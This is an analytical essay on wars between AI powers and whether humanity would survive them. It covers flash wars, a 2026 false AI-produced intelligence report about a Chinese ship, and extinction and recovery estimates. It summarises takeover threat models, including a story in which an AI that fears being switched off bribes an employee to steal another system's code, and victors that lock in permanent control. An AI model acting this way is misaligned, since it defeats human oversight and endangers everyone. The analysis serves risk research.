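If each side answered every attack with one 50% larger, the tenth reply would be about 58 times as large as the first attack. Leaders would have ten days to call a halt if replies came once a day, but only ten seconds if they came once a second. In the 2010 flash crash, prices soon began to recover after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in an important contract for five seconds, but no one has the authority to impose such a pause on two armies.

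Nobody has yet seen a flash war, and physical weapons would slow one down because even a fast drone takes minutes or hours to reach a distant target. The danger is greatest in cyberspace and where two fleets of autonomous drones are already close together. Militaries could also program their software to wait, or to answer an attack with a smaller one. But a commander who feared losing the whole fleet by waiting might not allow that.

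### A false report about a Chinese ship

A slower kind of AI error nearly caused a clash in 2026. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program circulated in the US military, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to Schuler's summary of the CNN article, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format made it look reliable.

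The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) describes an operation that officials called off after taking a closer look at the evidence, when aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board. CNN relied on four people familiar with the incident, one of whom said the intelligence report "almost started a war." CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

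Biddle reasonably argues that the incident deserves more attention than vague fears of rogue AI, but the claim that it could have led to human extinction skips many steps. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. It followed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious but did not go to war. Boarding a ship by force during a war would have been more dangerous, especially if someone had started shooting, but both governments would still have had many chances to stop.

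The incident is better evidence of how false information could break a limit that both sides want to keep. A country that wrongly believes its enemy has broken the limit may break it in return. Deliberate deception could have the same effect. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, has warned that simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

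### Promises to keep people in charge

Governments have mostly responded by promising that people will make the important decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having any. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that people should also be involved in major military decisions.

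The same month, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. They gave experts two years to write the text but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

Requiring a person to approve an attack would slow down flash wars, but it would help less against false reports. People were in charge throughout the incident with the Chinese ship, and they nearly boarded it because they trusted the report, although people also caught the mistake. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly argues that AI in the systems that inform leaders could give them false confidence, even if they alone decide whether to launch nuclear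 weapons. Leaders therefore also need a way to check where their information came from, and enough time to do it.

Human control is also a poor focal point because a country under attack can't tell whether a person approved the missile. Each side could suspect the other of cheating and quietly hand more decisions to its own machines. Visible limits, such as keeping armies from crossing a river or autonomous drones a certain distance from a border, would be easier to enforce.

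### Who suffers in a limited war

A limited war can be total for the people who live where it is fought. In the Korean War, the powers set limits to protect what they most wanted to keep. Those limits protected American, Soviet and most Chinese civilians but did not cover Korea, where the war probably killed around two million Korean civilians.

A war between the United States and China that stayed in and around Taiwan would be limited in the same sense. Most Americans and Chinese might be fairly safe, but Taiwan's 23 million people would be living on the battlefield. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and most of its food, so a long blockade could kill many more people than the fighting.

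Proxy wars might also last longer if AI powers supplied the weapons. Public anger over dead soldiers helped push the United States out of Vietnam and the Soviet Union out of Afghanistan. A power that sent only drones would not face that pressure, and it might value the war as a chance to test its weapons. Confidence that a war will stay small can also make leaders more willing to start one. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox, an idea they developed to explain why nuclear rivals that avoid fighting each other directly may still fight through proxies.

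Careful targeting would not protect everyone. In late February 2026, an American missile strike on a school in Iran killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and that its computer systems did not share information properly. The United States was using AI on a large scale to select targets in that war. These findings don't show that AI chose the school, and better AI might have found the note.

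A limited war between two AI systems that cared about neither side's people could be even harder on bystanders. States usually try to keep a war away from their own citizens, so the limits protect at least those people. These AIs would have no citizens to protect. If they agreed to spare each other's data centers and fight over mines and farmland instead, the people living on that land would be caught in the fighting, whatever country they lived in.

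## Would humanity survive, and in what condition?

If AI powers fought a war without limits, some people would very probably still be alive when it ended. Eight billion people live across six continents and thousands of islands, and an army trying to beat another army has no reason to go to most of those places. The survivors' fate would depend on how many there were, whether they could grow food, and who had won.

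### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They examined only whether an AI could kill every human, and set aside whether it would want to and any catastrophe that left survivors.

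Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. An AI that launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads couldn't hit everyone directly. Even if it targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. This conclusion depends on the size of today's arsenals, which an automated arms industry could enlarge.

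The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI's main difficulty would be communities that isolated themselves as soon as they understood the danger, which it would have to find and kill some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team's conclusion about this scenario: "we cannot rule out the possibility."

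The climate case came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, though it was unclear what AI would add to it.

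A few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gas may not be enough to make the whole Earth unlivable. Sulfur hexafluoride is one of the strongest greenhouse gases known. Each part per billion in the air weighs about 26 million tonnes and traps about 0.57 watts per square meter, so 300 million tonnes would trap between 6 and 7 watts per square meter. At 0.8°C per watt, that would eventually warm the Earth by about 5°C, which would be a disaster but would leave the far north livable. An attacker would probably need several times as much gas, or a more effective mixture. The world now releases only about 9,000 tonnes of sulfur hexafluoride a year, so the attacker would need an enormous new chemical industry.

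Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. The team did not study wars between AI powers, but such a war would make some of the four much easier to get.

| What the AI would need | How a war might change this |
|---|---|
| The aim of killing everyone | Very little, because a belligerent mainly wants to win |
| Control of weapons, factories or chemical plants | Governments might hand it over to fight faster |
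| The ability to win people's help and hide its purpose | Wartime secrecy would make hiding easier |
| The ability to keep running without people | Governments might pay for this in case their workers died |

The most important obstacle to human extinction is that someone would have to intend it. A belligerent that had defeated its enemy would have no military reason to search the Andes for surviving villages. According to The Sociable, the RAND team thought extinction implausible in all three of its scenarios unless someone was trying to cause it.

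That conclusion covers only three methods, and an AI's industry might kill everyone even if the AI didn't intend it. Critics of the study also pointed out that conquerors seldom need to kill most of their enemies. The Netherlands had about 9 million people in May 1940, but its army surrendered soon after German bombers killed around a thousand people in Rotterdam. An AI that had won control of the world in a similar way could spend centuries killing the survivors, if it wanted to. Extinction therefore seems more likely after a war than during one.

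The RAND team considered combined attacks. A pathogen would not have to kill more than 99% of people if missiles then hit the remaining population centers. A small group of survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### How few survivors would be enough?

The most detailed attempt to answer this is *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* by Luisa Rodriguez. She judges how likely each of three catastrophes would be to lead to extinction within about a generation.

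| Killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and a worse winter | Fairly unlikely |

She is optimistic mainly because survivors would inherit a great deal. Food in shops and warehouses could feed a reduced population for one to ten years while people learned to farm, and between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming. The main evidence against her view comes from lost explorers. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for centuries, because they didn't know how to hunt there. Most city dwellers would also lack the skills to feed themselves, but some survivors would have them.

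Most people could die even if humanity survived. In the mildest case, where 4 billion people live through the initial catastrophe, Rodriguez doubts that civilization would collapse. If it did, she expects only tens of millions of people to survive indefinitely, so nearly all of the initial survivors would die.

Rodriguez also calculates the chance of extinction if the survivors live in *n* separate groups, each with a chance *p* of dying out, whatever happens to the others. The chance that every group dies out is *pⁿ*. With 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, it is 45%, but she doubts that a group of 100,000 would be that likely to die out.

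The weak point is the assumption that each group's fate is independent, which she acknowledges. Let *c* be the chance that a single cause kills every group. The chance of extinction becomes

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

If *c*, the chance that a single threat kills every group, is 10%, the chance of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are. A drought or an earthquake can't kill people on every continent, so *c* is small for most natural disasters. It could be much larger after a war between AI powers, because mirror bacteria or machines that hunted people could reach every group. We can infer very little about such threats from the resilience of past societies.

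Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without a ruined climate. The minimum population for genetic viability is much lower, perhaps 100 to 1,000 people. About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews today descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. A population of a few thousand would be in danger mainly because one bad harvest or epidemic could kill most of it. Rodriguez calls her work a first step, and some of it rests on only five to ten hours of research, so her threshold for likely extinction could easily be off by a factor of ten.

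### Could the survivors rebuild?

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers from it. He is fairly optimistic about recovery. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people in the 14th century, and European civilization survived.

Rodriguez was optimistic about recovery too. In an unfinished draft that drew on conversations with Haydn Belfield, a catastrophic risk researcher, she considered survivors who had lost both industry and farming. It took at least 200,000 years to get from the first *Homo sapiens* to modern industry. She guessed that leftover tools, books and memories would make rebuilding 3 to 90 times faster. Her optimistic guess was 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic one was 1,000 to 33,000. She thought natural disasters were unlikely to wipe people out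 in that time, so she put the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%.

She has since become less confident, mainly because of climate change. Farming began after the last ice age, when the climate became warmer and more stable, and extreme warming could make farming much harder for thousands of years. Readers raised other obstacles. People have already burned the coal and oil that were easiest to reach, and much of the richest phosphate, which farmers need for fertilizer, has washed into the sea. Without cheap energy, the population might grow as fast as the economy and stay poor. A disease that spread whenever people lived close together could keep them from building cities.

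Other readers thought she was too pessimistic. One argued that 200 years might be enough, because past inventors had to discover what was possible, while survivors would know that engines and aircraft work and could take old ones apart. That knowledge would help, but it wouldn't replace the missing fuel. Survivors would have scrap metal, rivers for water power and plenty of wood, but it is hard to say whether those would be enough. *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* points out that the likelihood of recovery affects what people should work on now. If recovery is likely, it might be better to focus on preventing extinction or permanent tyranny.

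Rodriguez's estimate includes only natural threats, which is its largest gap. After a war between AI powers, survivors might also face drones still operating under wartime orders, or a pathogen that kept coming back. If these threats gave humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years but less than a 4% chance of lasting 33,000, so a slow recovery would be much more dangerous than a quick one.

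### Surviving under a permanent victor

People could also survive in large numbers and still lose their future, if they could never remove the victor.

Dictatorships have always ended so far. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after 12 years. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, until its own leaders lost faith in the system and could not hold it together. Other regimes have fallen to revolts, or have changed course when a ruler died.

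A victor with superintelligence might be able to prevent all of these. If it had won a world war, it would face no foreign armies. AI could watch everyone for signs of a plot, and robot soldiers would not change sides. An AI ruler would not die of old age. It could also keep many copies of its goals, compare them regularly, and correct any that had changed, so its successors would have exactly the same goals.

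Permanence is a matter of degree. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of falling within 69 years. If the victor reduced the annual risk to 1 in 100,000, the regime would have an even chance of lasting 69,000 years, which is several times as long as people have farmed.

Martin treats war and permanent totalitarianism as separate routes to catastrophe. In a scenario called "Silent Strings", an alliance of powerful interest groups takes over the world without a war by dominating industry, spreading AI propaganda and selling surveillance systems. Martin rates this kind of outcome less plausible than an AI war, partly because totalitarian states are rare and a modest increase in authoritarianism seems more likely. But a war could also lead to totalitarianism, since it could remove rival governments much faster than propaganda could. Frightened survivors might also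 welcome surveillance that protected them from hidden pathogens or drones, and later be unable to end it.

Martin also considers a permanent regime whose values seem acceptable but can never improve. Many rulers in 1700 thought of themselves as good people, but if they had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might still be legal in much of the world.

Whether any victor could do this is uncertain. Copies of an AI that ran different continents might come to disagree about what their shared goals required, and a ruler who depended on AI might lose control of it. Nobody has tested whether an AI can keep its goals unchanged through even ten years of learning and self-improvement. A victor might also choose to give power back.

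### The war that people survive

Critch and Tsimerman's story of two AI systems that win a world war shows how the decisive loss can come long before humanity dies out. The first AI runs a social media company's posts. It realizes that people could switch it off, so it uses a robot and a bag of cash to get an employee of another company to steal the code of a more capable system.

After the war, some survivors fall in love with AIs whose job is to keep them calm. They don't notice the victors building an economy that can run without humans, because people no longer have the power to investigate such things. By the time the AIs harvest the biosphere, nobody can resist. On the four-level severity scale, the existential catastrophe happens when the AIs win the war, even though extinction comes later.

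The ending of the story is the least convincing part, because an AI with any reason to keep people alive would give up very little energy by sparing living things. The middle is more plausible. People who live comfortably under a victor may have no way of knowing whether it still needs them.

Critch and Tsimerman classify each story by whether states, institutions, individuals, AI or no one intended to kill. In the story about individuals, small groups who want humanity dead rehearse their attack in realistic simulations until it works. The categories cover every possible case, but they sort by motive rather than by what happens. A war between states that killed almost everyone would count as intentional even if each government meant to kill only its enemies. The RAND team, by contrast, asked about an intention to kill everyone.

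The taxonomy covers only killing, so it also leaves out victors who keep people alive under permanent control. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately excluded extinction through falling birth rates as well. A victor could cause this without violence, for example by making artificial companions so appealing that people stopped having children.

### Half of humanity, or nearly all of it?

In notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about 50% of people would die on average, and there would be about a 25% chance of everyone dying within 300 years. The 50% is an average over very different outcomes, so it isn't a prediction that half of humanity would survive.

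He reaches these figures by adding up three causes of death.

| Cause | Estimated deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average death toll across all cases is about half of humanity (25% plus 26%).

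Much of this depends on his estimate of an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. One reader of the notes put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%, arguing that developers skilled enough to make an AI care about real people would probably have prevented the takeover too. If the reader's estimate is right, the AIs' industry would probably kill almost everyone.

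In 2026 another writer on AI, Levin, replied that outcomes would cluster at the two extremes. Levin gave a 63% chance that superintelligence would kill less than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it would kill everyone or leave only a tiny number in zoo-like conditions, and an 8% chance of anything in between. Levin expected about 89% of people to die if there were a takeover.

These figures are consistent if every takeover kills at least 1% of people. The two deadlier outcomes then include all takeovers, and their combined probability is 37%. Dividing 29 by 37 gives a 78% chance that a takeover causes extinction or near-extinction. If the other takeovers kill about half of humanity on average, they add 11 points, which brings the expected share of people killed in a takeover to 89%.

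| If misaligned AIs take over | Greenblatt | Levin |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of people killed | About 50% | About 89% |
| Chance that everyone dies | About 25% | Up to about 78%, including cases with a tiny remnant |

Levin gives several reasons to expect that either few people or nearly everyone would die. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so they would either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths can soar. Levin also compares humanity to the passengers on an airliner. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. Finally, an AI might irrationally kill people even if this harmed its own interests.

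The argument about resistance is persuasive for a single AI facing all of humanity, but the airliner is a poor comparison because its passengers all crash together, while humanity is spread across a planet. Even deliberate extermination has often killed many of the people it targeted but left many others alive. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about two-thirds of Europe's Jews, and some of the rest survived mainly because other armies defeated Germany in time.

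Neither Greenblatt nor Levin estimates deaths from a war between AI powers. Such a war would probably make intermediate outcomes more likely than Levin expects. One side might protect its own people while its weapons killed most of the enemy's, and neutral countries might not be bombed but lose their food imports. If the war ended in a draw, those differences between populations could last.

A war would also weaken some of Greenblatt's reassurance, because AIs that care only slightly about people might not spare them in an industrial race. He gives about a 30% chance that the AIs would care strongly. If only strong concern would be enough, the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of people could rise from 25% to as much as 70%. The 70% figure assumes that the AIs want to expand quickly and can't agree on a truce, so it is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

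Greenblatt doesn't think the exact numbers matter much, because people who want to prevent a takeover have about as much reason to do so whether it would kill a quarter of humanity or nine-tenths.

### How researchers rank war

Martin's review builds on an August 2020 survey that Clarke and colleagues sent to 135 researchers on AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. Clarke and colleagues asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several causes was. One cause, which Martin calls "AI-Driven War", was a war between humans that AI had made worse and that would not otherwise have been an existential catastrophe.

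The median answer for each of the five named causes, including war, was between 10% and 12.5%. Three of the five involved AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. "Other scenarios" got 20%, more than any named cause. The researchers disagreed widely, and for every cause at least one gave a probability of 70% or more. They also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

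A 10% answer means that war would be the cause in a tenth of the cases where AI leads to an existential catastrophe. A respondent who gave that answer and thought such a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening would put the risk from war at 1%. The question left out wars between AI systems that had escaped human control, which respondents would have had to place under another heading. The survey is also more than six years old.

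A newer survey uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds and could read each other's reasons before revising their ratings. On average, they gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the danger.

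Catastrophic harm could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina did that much damage in 2005 but killed fewer than 2,000 people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different kinds of harm. Their result is good evidence that experts are worried about AI weapons, but it is almost no evidence about whether humanity would survive a war fought with them.

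### Outcomes by victor and by damage

The outcome for humanity would depend on who won as well as how much the war destroyed. The grid below is a rough judgment based on the arguments above. No study has estimated the chance of each outcome.

| Damage when the fighting stops | An AI serving some humans wins | An indifferent AI wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most industry survives | Most people live, perhaps under rulers they can never remove | People live until the AI's industry needs their land or air | Most people live, but the rivals may fight again |
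| Civilization collapses | The winner could rebuild quickly, but might help only its own side | Scattered survivors can't stop the AI's industry from expanding | Billions die, and the rest probably recover over centuries or longer |
| Only a few thousand people survive | Humanity probably continues, descended mostly from the winner's people | Extinction is likely | Extinction is more likely than not |

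If an AI indifferent to humans were in control, the amount of damage from the war would make little difference in the long run. A light war might leave 7 billion people alive, but they would have no more control over their future than a few thousand survivors would. They would, however, have more time and a better chance of finding a way to make the AI want them alive.

If nobody won, the damage would matter most, because the survivors would have to rebuild by themselves. This is the situation that research on collapse describes best. A draw that left most industry standing would avoid a permanent victor, but two armed rivals would remain. If they had a 10% chance of fighting again in each decade, the chance of another war within a century would be 65%.

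If the winning AI served some humans, the outcome would depend on which ones. An AI that answered to an elected government might feed its former enemies, much as the United States helped rebuild West Germany and Japan. An AI that answered to one person might not, and nobody else could force it to. Automated factories could restore power and food far faster than survivors working by hand, so the victor might save billions of people after a collapse, but it could demand their obedience in return.
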